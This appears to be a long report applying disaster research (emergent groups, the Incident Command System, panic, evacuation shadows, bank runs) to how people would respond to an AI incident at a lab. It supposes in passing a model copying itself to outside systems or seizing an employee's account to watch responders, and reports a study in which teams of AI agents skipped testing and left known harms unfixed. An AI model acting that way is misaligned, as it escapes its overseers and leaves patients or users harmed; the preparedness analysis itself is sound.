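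Forrest (1974), in *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups*, assumed that emergent groups appear when a crisis creates a need that existing organisations cannot or will not meet. Forrest looked for such groups during the 1970 California brush fires by asking officials at command posts which needs nobody was meeting. Many leads came to nothing, and groups tended to dissolve quickly, so the five that Forrest studied were probably more durable and better organised than most. New groups do not always form. *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compares three community emergencies that produced them with two that did not.

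Twigg and Mosel (2017), in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, reviewed 120 documents on the subject. They describe groups whose members come and go and whose tasks change as needs change. These groups have little or no leadership structure, so outsiders cannot tell whom to talk to. That matters little when the task is filling sandbags, but more when another company calls a lab to ask whether the lab's model is still on the lab's own servers.

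### How ordinary jobs produce leaders

People often take charge early in an emergency because their everyday job already makes them responsible for others. *Role Expansion in Disaster* (1989), by the sociologists Johnston and Johnson, examines how employees behaved in the 1977 Beverly Hills Supper Club fire, which killed 165 people. Many employees kept doing their jobs and extended their normal duties to deal with the fire, which disaster researchers call role extension.

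The journalist Amanda Ripley describes in *The Unthinkable* (2008) how waiters warned their own tables, and hostesses led out the guests they had seated but passed by other sections. About 60 percent of employees tried to help, compared with 17 percent of guests. These accounts come mainly from police interviews, in which employees had some reason to make themselves look good. But researchers also found employees extending their usual roles in the 2003 Station nightclub fire in Rhode Island, so the evidence comes from more than one fire.

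Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, describes employees as having to balance their own escape against their professional commitments and a feeling of responsibility for the guests. Helping did not depend on rank. Walter Bailey, an 18-year-old busboy, walked onto the stage of the club's largest room without waiting for a manager's order, interrupted two comedians and told the audience where the exits were, which probably saved hundreds of people.

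Role extension produces leaders quickly and without orders, but it leaves gaps between people's duties. In the club, the guests at risk were those no employee saw as their responsibility. In a lab, the engineer who runs a storage system will probably secure it well, but may not ask whether the model has copied itself to a system someone else runs. The more a failure spreads across teams, the less the lab can rely on people looking after their own part.

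Formal authority also holds up better than many people expect. Quarantelli reports that the chain of command very seldom breaks down in established organisations. When senior officials are absent, middle-ranking and even junior staff make decisions they would not normally make, including in rigid bureaucracies. A more common problem is that senior people work around the clock until their judgement suffers, and whoever takes over lacks vital information because nobody wrote it down. The same could easily happen in an AI incident that lasts several days. Computer logs would show what the systems did, but not why an incident leader decided against disconnecting a data centre.

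### Whether staff abandon their posts

*Reporting for Duty* (Trainor and Barsky, 2011) reviewed research on emergency workers going back to 1950 and found that hardly any desert their jobs in real disasters. Managers sometimes fear that employees will leave to look after their families, and in surveys about hypothetical disasters, between 20 and 68 percent of workers say they would be unwilling or unable to work.

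In one of the surveys, about 80 percent of employees said they would report for work in a snowstorm, and 48 percent during an outbreak of SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Actual absence in both kinds of event has been much lower than these answers imply. Trainor and Barsky therefore distrust similar forecasts for events nobody has yet experienced, such as a large radiological attack. They also suspect that the survey questions lead people to overstate absence, because the questions describe the illness from the outset as unknown and potentially deadly, whereas in a real outbreak people would learn this gradually, while already at work with their colleagues. They still allow that a long, unfamiliar and very deadly event might turn out differently.

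Trainor and Barsky found one notable exception, the New Orleans police after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Of 1,450 officers, 240 reportedly never showed up, and the department fired 51 for abandoning their posts. The desertion rate was therefore between 4 and 17 percent, depending on how many of the absent officers could have come. Observers mostly blamed problems the department had before the storm, including low morale, too few officers and poor planning, though no one had analysed the case in detail when Trainor and Barsky wrote.

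Worry about family is much more common than desertion. Emergency workers want to know whether their relatives are safe and feel they should be helping them. Canadian nurses during the SARS outbreak feared carrying the infection home. In real disasters this worry has mostly caused strain and distraction. People find it easier to keep working if they can reach their families and someone is looking after their children.

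Lab staff have fewer reasons to leave than these workers had, since few AI incidents would endanger them or their relatives, and many staff could work from home. But several plans may rely on the same person. Trainor and Barsky cite a study of metropolitan Atlanta in which 22 percent of fire and rescue personnel also worked for at least one other public safety agency. The same double-counting could occur if three teams at a lab each rely on the same security specialist, or if several labs retain the same outside firm.

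### Waiting for permission to stop

Staff who stay at their posts can also do harm by carrying on as normal. On 6 July 1988 an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, whose managers kept pumping even though they knew Piper was burning. Oil flowed back through the pipes and fed the fire. Claymore's manager did not have permission from the company's control centre to stop, and Tartan's was following a superior's instructions. A shutdown was expensive, because restarting production could take days.

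The disaster killed 167 people. On Piper itself, many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block and waited for an evacuation order that never came. Some of the 61 survivors lived because they disregarded their training and jumped into the sea. Shutting down the other platforms earlier would have removed some of the fuel, but it might not have saved Piper. The large gas pipelines would have taken hours to empty, and one of them burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion.

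This seems to conflict with Quarantelli's finding that junior people take charge when they have to. A plausible explanation is that they do so when they cannot reach anyone senior, and the managers on Claymore and Tartan had someone to ask. One accident cannot establish this, but if it is right, good communications could slow a response. An engineer at an AI lab can nearly always call a manager, who can call a vice-president. Stopping a training run or a paid service is also expensive. A written rule letting the engineer act alone would remove one reason to ask, but perhaps not the fear of being wrong.

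### The Incident Command System

Fire services developed the best-known method for deciding who is in charge. After southern California's disastrous 1970 wildfire season, reviewers found that agencies used conflicting radio codes and had no clear hierarchy, and that some crews had sent themselves to fires without telling anyone. In response, the agencies created the Incident Command System, which has one incident commander and four sections, for operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. The commander does all these jobs at first and hands them over as the incident grows. Each person reports to one supervisor, and everyone uses the same vocabulary.

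The system also limits each supervisor's span of control, the number of people who report to them. Fire Engineering's *HROs* gives a range of three to seven, with five as the ideal. If each supervisor has five subordinates, a commander and the two levels below make 31 people (1 + 5 + 25), and a third level brings the total to 156. A commander who supervised 30 people directly would need an hour to speak to each of them for two minutes.

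After the attacks of September 2001, the US government made federal preparedness money conditional on adopting the system. Some technology companies also use it. Google, for example, based its outage procedure on it, so many engineers at AI labs will already have come across the idea of an incident commander.

Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts made the best academic case for the incident command system in a 2001 study of one fire department that used it. They found that the department's hierarchy was flexible, although a strict hierarchy would be expected to adapt slowly, and they offered three reasons. Commanders could expand or dismantle the structure as the fire changed, and could temporarily let a more expert subordinate make the decisions. The department allowed crews to improvise within limits. Members also worked hard to keep a shared understanding of the situation, so that one crew's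 improvisation did not endanger another.

In *Community Emergency Planning*, Dynes argued against command and control, which he said borrows from the military and wrongly assumes that disaster leaves society in chaos, so that somebody must impose order. He thought that most people and organisations keep working, and that planners should help them coordinate. Quarantelli likewise writes that responders have to create coordination and that nobody can impose it. He adds that organisations often agree to coordinate without agreeing on what this means. Some think it means telling others what they are about to do, and others think it means putting a few officials in charge of everything.

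Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, examined the system's use in nine disasters involving federal urban search and rescue teams. They concluded that it works best when its users belong to a community, the demands are routine for them and few new groups or practices are emerging. They expected the government to fall short in its attempt to make the system the basis of all disaster management.

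These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Bigley and Roberts watched people who trained together and used the system every day, which is close to the situation in which Buck and colleagues found that it works. Much of the flexibility that Bigley and Roberts admired depended on that shared experience, which an organisation does not gain by copying the system's chart.

This suggests that at an AI lab the system should work fairly well among engineers who already use it for outages, but less well once the response involves lawyers, executives, another company's security team and a government office, who may not recognise the commander's authority. CleanTechnica's *The Real AI Safety Discussion That Just Isn’t Happening*, an opinion piece from June 2026, calls for an Incident Command System for AI and argues that a chat channel will not be enough if a model running a power grid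 fails. It also calls for labs, utilities and officials to build working relationships beforehand. The evidence from the nine disasters suggests that these relationships matter more than the command structure.

### Uninvited help

News of an emergency brings people, messages and supplies that nobody asked for. Fritz and J. H. Mathewson described this in 1957 and called it convergence. They noted that some people are returning to their homes or are anxious about relatives, some want to help, and others are curious or hope to profit.

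Volunteers can arrive in enormous numbers. Twigg and Mosel report that 30,000 to 40,000 unaffiliated volunteers came to the World Trade Center site after the September 11 attacks, and that the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of assistance in two and a half weeks. Volunteers need supervision and something to do. According to Quarantelli, an organisation that hasn't planned for them has to take regular staff away from urgent work to invent tasks and provide training, and the volunteers often become a hindrance.

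At a lab, people would converge on a chat channel or video call, and because joining takes one click, the crowd could form much faster than at a fire. If 60 people joined in the first half hour and each asked one question that took the incident leader a minute to answer, the leader would need an hour to answer them all. Meanwhile, useful messages would scroll out of sight, and people may give more weight to a confident guess from a well-known researcher than to a log entry from someone they have never heard of. An attacker or misbehaving model that had taken over an employee's account could also use the crowded channel to watch the response and join in.

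A small channel can miss important news, which often arrives elsewhere. Quarantelli gives the example of a head nurse in an emergency room who hears things that never reach the hospital's managers. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a customer support agent who takes the first complaint.

Uninvited helpers are sometimes useful. During the 2005 floods in Mumbai, informal technicians repaired office equipment and restored communications, which kept businesses running. At a lab, the person who understands an obscure part of the network may not be on any list of responders. Moynihan, a scholar of public administration who examined Hurricane Katrina and other cases, recommends that commanders train responders beforehand and also create a way for unexpected helpers, such as church volunteers, to join the response. A lab could similarly have one person receive offers of help while the commander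 works in a smaller channel.

### When staff reject a decision: OpenAI in November 2023

All of this assumes that people broadly accept who is entitled to decide, which they did not at OpenAI in November 2023. The crisis there was about leadership and trust, not a technical incident, but it shows how a dispute over authority can unfold at a leading lab.

On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took over for the weekend, and the board then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Murati signed it, and so did Ilya Sutskever, a director who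 had voted for the dismissal. By Wednesday Altman was returning as chief executive with a mostly new board. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not keep him out, because the staff could leave and another company was ready to employ them. Three people served as chief executive within five days. If a model had failed that weekend, an engineer who needed the chief executive's approval for a shutdown might reasonably have wondered whose approval counted. Quarantelli observes that authority already weak in normal times weakens further in a disaster.

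This case is weak evidence about AI incidents because nothing dangerous was happening, the dispute lasted days, and employees stood to lose a popular leader and a lot of money. Staff who resist the dismissal of a chief executive may still immediately obey an order to stop a model. The case is most relevant to a long incident in which the board and the executives disagree about whether to keep a valuable system running.

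### AI systems as advisers and responders

Responders at a lab will often ask an AI system what to do. Earlier experiments suggest that they may follow its advice too readily. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had 26 participants follow a robot to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an exit, although half had just watched it lose its way. In small follow-up trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave by the door they had come in through. As in the smoke-filled room study, the participants may have trusted a university to keep them safe.

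More recent experiments involve advice instead of physical guidance. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone strike and then had a robot comment on each choice. The robot's comments were random, yet when it disagreed, participants changed their minds well over half the time. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

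The AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than the models that labs use in late 2026. A stronger model's advice is more often worth following, but engineers who see good advice nearly every day get little practice at spotting bad advice. In an AI incident, the advice may also come from a copy of the model that has failed. No one has tested experienced lab staff in that situation.

AI systems can also be the responders, often in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams look after safety as well as a single AI agent does. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose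 between safety and cost. Catching 95 percent of the 28 cases in the test set meant treating at least 27 of the 100 patients. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

A single agent mostly favoured safety, but a team of nine copies of the same model, one managing and eight writing code, often did not. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. However, more capable models did not always do worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

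The agents' transcripts showed signs of diffusion of responsibility, much as in the bystander research. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and so less likely to find that it missed patients. When they did find harm, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault often lay outside their assigned part. The hostesses who passed by other people's tables behaved similarly.

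Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more, though unevenly. The most reliable remedy on both programming tasks combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the managing agent.

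The result is more certain than the explanation that responsibility was diffused. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams after the researchers allowed for which model was in use. The difference shrank to 4 points once they also allowed for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. But another AI model had coded those behaviours from the transcripts, with access to each run's outcome. The researchers instructed it not to infer the behaviours from the outcome, but it may have done so anyway. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less well on the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks was an emergency.

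Human engineers may not respond to the same remedies. The experiment is more directly relevant to labs that let teams of AI agents investigate alerts or contain an incident. It suggests that somebody in those labs, human or AI, should be responsible for the whole system and have the power to change any part of it.

### Who will lead at a lab

In the first hours of an AI incident, the people in charge will probably be those whose ordinary jobs bring them closest to the failing system, even if the plan names someone else. They will look after their own systems well and neglect the areas between teams. Almost all staff will stay, and exhaustion will cause more trouble than desertion. Many people will join the main chat channel, and a few of them will form a group to do something that no department has been assigned. When a shutdown would be expensive and a senior manager is available, engineers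 will tend to ask before shutting the system down.

The evidence is strong that responders rarely desert and that convergence and new groups are common, since researchers have seen all three in many kinds of disaster over several decades. The evidence is moderate for role extension, which they have documented in detail in only a few fires, and for the claim that the Incident Command System works best among people who already train together. The prediction that engineers will wait for permission is weaker because it relies heavily on accidents like Piper Alpha. It could well be wrong about a lab whose staff regularly stop systems without asking.

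The experiments on AI advice and AI teams are more recent and better controlled, but none took place in a real emergency. They moderately support the prediction that staff will defer too much to an AI adviser, but they can't be used to estimate how often staff would do so when they already suspect the model.

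## Whether the public panics, flees or helps

If an AI incident spreads beyond the lab, it will affect people who are not covered by any plan. They may lose power, access to their money or a service they use every day, or they may only hear that an AI system is out of control and wonder what to do. Officials often expect the public to panic, and much of the public agrees. *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* surveyed 448 people in the United Kingdom, and the students, football stewards and members of the general public among them thought that crowds panic in emergencies. Most disaster researchers disagree, partly because of what they have observed and partly because they define panic more narrowly.

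### What Quarantelli meant by panic

Quarantelli set out the standard definition of panic in a 1954 article, which Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*. He defined it as an acute fear in which people lose self-control and then flee in a way that is "nonsocial" and nonrational. His evidence came from more than 150 of the Chicago team's interviews after explosions, plane crashes, fires and an earthquake, and from over 200 eyewitness accounts of other crises.

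Flight is nonsocial when people ignore their ordinary ties to others. One woman thought a bomb had hit her house and ran out, leaving her baby in his crib. She went back for him when she saw that the explosion had been across the street. Flight is nonrational when people consider no way of dealing with the danger except getting out.

Panic in this sense can still be the right thing to do. When gas filled houses in Brighton, New York, in 1951, residents ran outside without getting in one another's way. Their flight wasn't random, since some housewives headed for the back door they normally used even though the front door was nearer. Quarantelli thought that people in a panic very rarely trampled one another.

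In a later summary, Quarantelli wrote that people panic only when they see a very sudden and direct threat to their lives in a small space, think they can still escape by their own efforts, and think nobody around them can help. Auf der Heide adds that the way out usually seems to be closing. People who know they are trapped, as in a sunken submarine, tend not to panic because they have no hope of escape. A nightclub fire can meet all these conditions, but a flood or an earthquake rarely does.

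These conditions identify where panic is possible better than they predict when it will happen. Mawson (2005), in *Understanding Mass Panic and Other Collective Responses to Threat and Disaster*, points out that soldiers have sometimes fled across open country where nothing blocked their escape, but people who face both danger and closing exits often stay. In a 1951 study, only 12 to 25 percent of adults fled when they learned that their building was on fire or that a flash flood was coming. Most of the others moved about aimlessly. Mawson thinks that people under threat mainly look for familiar people and places, even when this means going towards the danger.

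Few AI incidents would meet Quarantelli's conditions for panic. Someone who loses power at home, for example, has no escape route that is about to close. The most likely exceptions are places such as a packed stadium or a train in a tunnel, if an AI-driven failure cut the power and people thought worse was about to happen.

### What people did at Beverly Hills and in the London bombings

The Beverly Hills Supper Club fire is a good test because it met the conditions for panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes the Cabaret Room, where almost all the victims died. About 1,200 people were in the room, which had three exits. A few people tried the front exit, ran into smoke and turned back, while the others queued at the two side exits. When smoke and fire came in, some people screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them or drag them out of the way.

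The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements to the police. He found that competition increased as the danger became obvious, but that people were still picking one another up when they fell, according to Scientific American's *Crowd Control*, by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury. Loyalty to friends and relatives may have led to some deaths. *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025) reports that people in larger groups were more likely to die, possibly because they spent longer looking for one another.

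A grand jury nevertheless blamed the victims' "panic" in 1978. According to US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*, the grand jury noted in the same report that guests in the Cabaret Room had stayed in their seats after the warning until they could tell from the state of the room that they had to leave. Clarke thinks more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

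Everyday manners and affection for friends explain much of this behaviour, but they do not easily explain why people take risks for strangers. Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009), in *Everyone for themselves?*, suggest that an emergency can create a new group, an idea known as the shared-identity model of crowd behaviour. Passengers on a train normally think of themselves as separate individuals, but if a bomb goes off, the shared threat leads them to think of themselves as "us". They then care about and coordinate with one another, much as they would with members of any other group they belonged to.

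Drury and colleagues interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including two sinking ships, a hotel fire and the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in England. Independent judges coded the interviews. Survivors who described a common fate were more likely to report a strong sense of unity, and those who felt united reported more help and more ordinary courtesy, such as queuing.

The team then studied the bombings of 7 July 2005, when four suicide bombers killed 52 other people on three London Underground trains and a bus. It collected accounts, many of them published at the time, from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Survivors on the trains were in the dark among the dead and injured, with few announcements and no idea when help would come. The team counted reports of helping, such as sharing water or tying a tourniquet, and of selfishness, such as elbowing past people or ignoring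 a request for help. Reports of helping were far more common, and most interviewees described a feeling of togetherness.

These studies are good evidence that strangers often help one another, but weaker evidence about why. The sample of twenty-one people was small, and they volunteered by answering newspaper advertisements or through other contacts. Helping each other may also have led people to remember feeling united. An experiment partly avoids this last problem by using groups who shared an identity beforehand, such as support for the same football team. In a computer simulation of a fire in an Underground station, these participants pushed less and helped more. But they were in no real danger, and their pushing couldn't hurt anyone.

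The model suggests that people could behave very differently in an AI incident depending on where they are when it happens. In a blackout, neighbours can see that they are all affected. A warning about a rogue AI system might instead reach each person separately, on a phone, with nothing to show that others are in the same position, which would make them less likely to become a group.

### Cases in which people fled or looked after themselves

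Some evidence fits the researchers' view much less well. In July 1974 a terrorist bomb exploded in a room full of visitors at the Tower of London. A researcher, D. D. Smith, happened to be there, watched how people reacted and interviewed survivors afterwards. According to Aguirre's summary, 20 of the 80 people acted in panic, so panic was not rare there, and another 20 acted in a confused manner. This is one observer's account of one room, but researchers in this field are not usually present at the events they study.

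False alarms can also set off dangerous flight. In June 2017 thousands of football fans were watching a match on a big screen in Turin when robbers released pepper spray. People apparently took the disturbance for an attack and ran. The surges injured more than 1,500 people, many of whom fell on broken glass. Running may have been sensible given what people in the crowd knew, but it did as much harm as irrational flight would have done.

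Shipwrecks allow a more systematic comparison because there are records of who lived and who died. In 2010 the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the Titanic, which sank in 1912, with the Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. Between 30 and 40 percent of the people on each ship survived. On the Titanic about three quarters of the women lived, compared with about a fifth of the men, and children were also more likely to survive than adults. On the Lusitania women had no such advantage, and young adults of both sexes were the most likely to survive.

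Frey and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to time. The Titanic took two hours and 40 minutes to sink, and the Lusitania took 18 minutes. They argued that people's first impulse is to save themselves, and that social norms regain their influence only if there is time. This is plausible, but two shipwrecks are too few to establish it. The Lusitania was also listing so badly that its crew could launch only a handful of its 48 lifeboats, so physical strength would have mattered more even if everyone had behaved well.

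Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson tested the idea in 2012 with 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. They found no connection between how long a ship took to sink and how women's survival rate compared with men's. The Titanic was unusual. In their main sample, 61 percent of the crew survived, compared with 37 percent of male passengers, 27 percent of women and 15 percent of children. Elinder and Erixson summed up their findings as "every man for himself", although women did relatively better when the captain ordered that they go first.

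Survival rates alone do not establish that conclusion, because they do not show what people did. Crew members know where the lifeboats are, have practised using them and may already be on deck. When the ferry Estonia sank in the Baltic in 1994, it leaned so steeply that many people could barely reach an exit, let alone carry anyone else. Still, some crews do abandon their passengers. In 1991 the crew of the cruise ship Oceanos left more than 500 passengers on board off South Africa, and helicopters rescued them all.

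The shipwrecks are the strongest reason to doubt that people always behave well when only minutes remain. They also suggest that the people who know a system best tend to fare best when it fails, whatever their motives. In an AI incident, these would be the company's staff and larger customers, who could disconnect their systems or move their money while everyone else was still learning about the incident from the news.

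### Whether the definition makes panic impossible

An obvious objection to the claim that panic is rare is that researchers have defined panic so narrowly that it can hardly occur. They don't count running from a burning building, because that is sensible, or running but stopping to help a friend, because that is social. If people die in a crush, researchers blame the exits rather than panic.

The researchers have supplied some of the best arguments for this objection. Mawson says that calling any particular flight "panic" is arbitrary, because observers usually apply the label afterwards, especially if many people have died. Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters in a way that could show statistically that panic is rare. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) asks whether there is still any scientific reason to use the term. In a letter to Clarke, he abandoned the concept,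 adding that nearly 700 field studies had found only a few marginal instances.

Looking at what people did avoids the dispute over how to define panic. In the 1970s a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional news report of a nuclear accident, and newspapers reported widespread panic. Researchers then surveyed 1,089 people. Fewer than 10 percent had believed the broadcast. About 1 percent had done anything in response, mostly contacting relatives or neighbours, and nobody had fled. After the 2003 Station nightclub fire, the chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies showed no sign of blows or other violence.

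The evidence also supports physical explanations of crowd deaths fairly well. Eleven people died outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in 1979. About 8,000 people were waiting, and around 25 fell when the doors opened. Others tried to form a protective ring around them, but people further back could not see what was happening and kept pushing. In 2001, police at a football stadium in Ghana fired tear gas into a crowd whose exits were mostly locked, and 126 people died.

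The objection therefore counts against the slogan that panic is a myth, but it does not support the popular picture of a crowd that turns savage. It also shows that the narrow definition of panic leaves out much of what worries emergency planners. If thousands of families calmly drive out of a city where they could safely have stayed, they are not panicking in Quarantelli's sense, but their cars can still block an ambulance.

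### When people cannot see the danger

On 28 March 1979 a reactor partly melted down at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two days later Governor Dick Thornburgh advised the roughly 3,500 pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. A survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that about 144,000 people left from within 15 miles of the plant, around 40 times as many as the advice covered.

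Geographers who studied the accident called this an evacuation shadow, which occurs when people leave even though they are outside the group or area that officials have told to leave. About 60 percent of residents within five miles left, as did about a third of those between 10 and 15 miles away. Most people in the 15-mile zone stayed. Those who left mostly drove to friends or relatives, and large majorities of them said the situation had seemed dangerous and the information confusing.

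In hindsight they had little to fear, because the average radiation dose nearby was lower than that from a chest X-ray. But they could not have known this at the time, and the plant's owner had played down the accident. If radiation was dangerous for a pregnant woman four miles away, a family six miles away could reasonably worry about it too. Thornburgh's advice came on a Friday, and spending the weekend with relatives was an easy precaution against a small chance of cancer.

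A shadow evacuation can do harm even when each departure makes sense. In September 2005, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, more than two million people left the Houston area as Hurricane Rita approached Texas, many from places where nobody had told them to leave. Traffic stood still for many hours in extreme heat, and around 100 people died during the evacuation. Rita also shows that shadow evacuations can happen when the danger is visible.

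The 1987 accident at Goiânia, Brazil, caused a different kind of overload. Two men took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and sold parts of it for scrap. The machine contained radioactive caesium that glowed blue, and people passed it around and rubbed it on their skin. Four people died and 249 had detectable contamination. The authorities screened about 112,000 residents in a stadium, or roughly 450 for every person contaminated. Of the first 60,000 screened, about 5,000 had symptoms that resembled radiation sickness, such as rashes or vomiting, but none of those 5,000 was contaminated.

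Again, asking to be checked was reasonable, because people could not see or feel whether they had been exposed. Other reactions were crueller. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away people from Goiânia, sales of the region's produce fell sharply, and a crowd threw stones at the funeral of a six-year-old girl who had died from the radiation. Researchers find that people who share a danger help each other, but that help does not necessarily extend to people who seem to be a source of it.

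Almost nobody reacted to the Swedish broadcast because the story was short and listeners could soon find out it was false. Many people reacted at Three Mile Island because the accident was real, the news stayed confusing for days, and the governor had told some people to leave. An invisible danger alone does not seem to make large numbers of people leave. People react in large numbers when a credible source confirms the danger but cannot say clearly who is safe.

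There is very little direct evidence about how people react to digital threats. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalls going into a university computer lab as a student and falsely announcing that a virus was spreading. Students switched off their machines, pulled out cables, screamed and ran out of the room, and some lost their work. Several did not believe the pranksters when they confessed. Cantrill tells the story to criticise public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, and it is one person's memory of one night. Still, it is an example of people reacting strongly to a threat they could not check, when the obvious precaution took a second.

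An AI incident may offer nowhere to evacuate from, but it could still produce something like an evacuation shadow. If a lab told customers of one product to disconnect it, customers of its other products, and of other labs, might well disconnect too. A hospital that switched off a sound scheduling system as a precaution would be much like a family that left from 14 miles away. Many users would also want to know whether a model had read their files or taken over their accounts. At Goiânia, about one resident in nine went for screening. If the same share of a company's 10 million customers asked for a check, it would receive more than a million requests. There is no particular reason to expect the same share, but a support team sized only for the affected customers would probably be far too small.

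### Distrust that lasts

People who live through a natural disaster often feel closer to their neighbours for a while. Sociologists have found less of this closeness after technological accidents. William Freudenburg and others described "corrosive communities", in which residents argue for years about who is to blame, who has suffered and who deserves compensation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, researchers found continuing stress in the fishing town of Cordova, much of it related to the lawsuits. The Supreme Court did not settle the amount of punitive damages until 2008. More than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, psychologists found that people living near the plant still had higher stress hormone levels than comparison groups.

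A likely reason is that people expect a company or regulator to control its own technology, but don't expect anyone to control a storm. An accident suggests that the organisation cannot control the technology or did not bother to. Officials can then make this worse with false reassurance. Clarke describes how the US Army said that destroying its chemical weapons could not release any of the chemicals, but it later released some. Researchers found that many people nearby no longer believed the Army's promises.

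Natural disasters can also leave a great deal of bitterness, as Hurricane Katrina did, largely because people blamed the government for the levees and the rescue effort. Most of the studies cover a few communities in the United States, where lawsuits are common, and researchers chose places that had suffered badly. But an AI incident would have a company behind it and would be hard for outsiders to understand, and these features seem to produce distrust. People may be slower to believe the next warning, or may take more drastic precautions than they are advised to.

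### When the power goes out

An AI-driven attack or fault could also do harm that everyone notices immediately. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Investigators later traced the blackout to a cascade of excess voltage and found no cyberattack, but the public didn't know that at the time. Traffic lights, card payments, lifts and most mobile networks failed. Rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers from stranded trains. Power had returned almost everywhere by the next morning.

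Journalists described residents directing traffic, sharing battery radios and sitting outside bars that were selling off their cold beer. They also described queues for cash and shops running out of bottled water, batteries, torches and tinned food. People helped one another and also bought more than they needed, and both could happen on the same street.

Press reports are a poor substitute for a survey, and conditions that day were favourable, since the blackout began in daylight, in spring, and lasted less than a day. New York's blackout of July 1977 began on a hot evening during an economic slump. Looters and vandals hit more than 1,600 shops, and police made about 3,800 arrests. Yet the city stayed mostly calm during its blackouts of 1965 and 2003. Quarantelli reports that looting is very rare in disasters and that crime usually falls. New York in 1977 shows that there are serious exceptions,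 and that a city's condition before a blackout matters at least as much as the blackout itself.

### Runs and stockpiling

Queues like those for cash and water can form without anyone losing self-control. In 1951 the psychologist Alexander Mintz gave groups of people strings attached to cones inside a glass bottle whose neck was wide enough for only one cone at a time. Participants had to pull their cones out before rising water wet them. There were no serious jams when participants were trying to do well as a group, but the cones jammed more than half the time when Mintz offered individual rewards and fines. The participants weren't frightened, but each had a reason to go first once others might not wait.

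A bank run works the same way. Suppose 100 customers have each deposited $1,000. The bank keeps $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. If it had to sell those loans in a hurry, it would get only $60,000 for them. If customers withdraw money only when they need it, everyone eventually gets paid. If they all come today, the bank can raise only $80,000, so the first 80 customers get everything and the last 20 get nothing. Each customer should therefore wait or run depending on what they expect the others to do. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig formalised this logic in 1983 and showed that a run can destroy an otherwise sound bank.

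Johnson (1987), in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, compared the Beverly Hills fire and the Who concert with the 1985 run on Home State Savings Bank in Ohio, and found no support for panic theory in any of them. Johnson instead proposes "unregulated competition", in which people become selfish because of how they come to understand the situation.

Stockpiling is a slower version of the same problem. Say a shop gets 1,000 packs of toilet paper a week for 1,000 households that use one pack each. If a third of the households buy two packs, the shop will run out after serving about 750 households, leaving 250 with none. This can happen even if hardly anyone is greedy. In March 2020, the market research firm Kantar found that only about 3 percent of British shoppers had bought extraordinary amounts of pasta. Most of the extra demand came from people who added a few items or made an extra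 trip. *The truth about panic* (Reicher, Drury and Stott, 2020) argues that talk of "panic buying" makes things worse, because people who believe their neighbours are emptying the shelves have good reason to go shopping too.

Two recent cases suggest how an AI incident could set off a run on fuel or money. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and more than 10,000 petrol stations ran dry. There were shortages even in Florida, which gets most of its fuel by ship. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and were trying to take out another $100 billion the next, when regulators closed it. Most of the money was above the limit for deposit insurance, and customers could move it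 from their phones.

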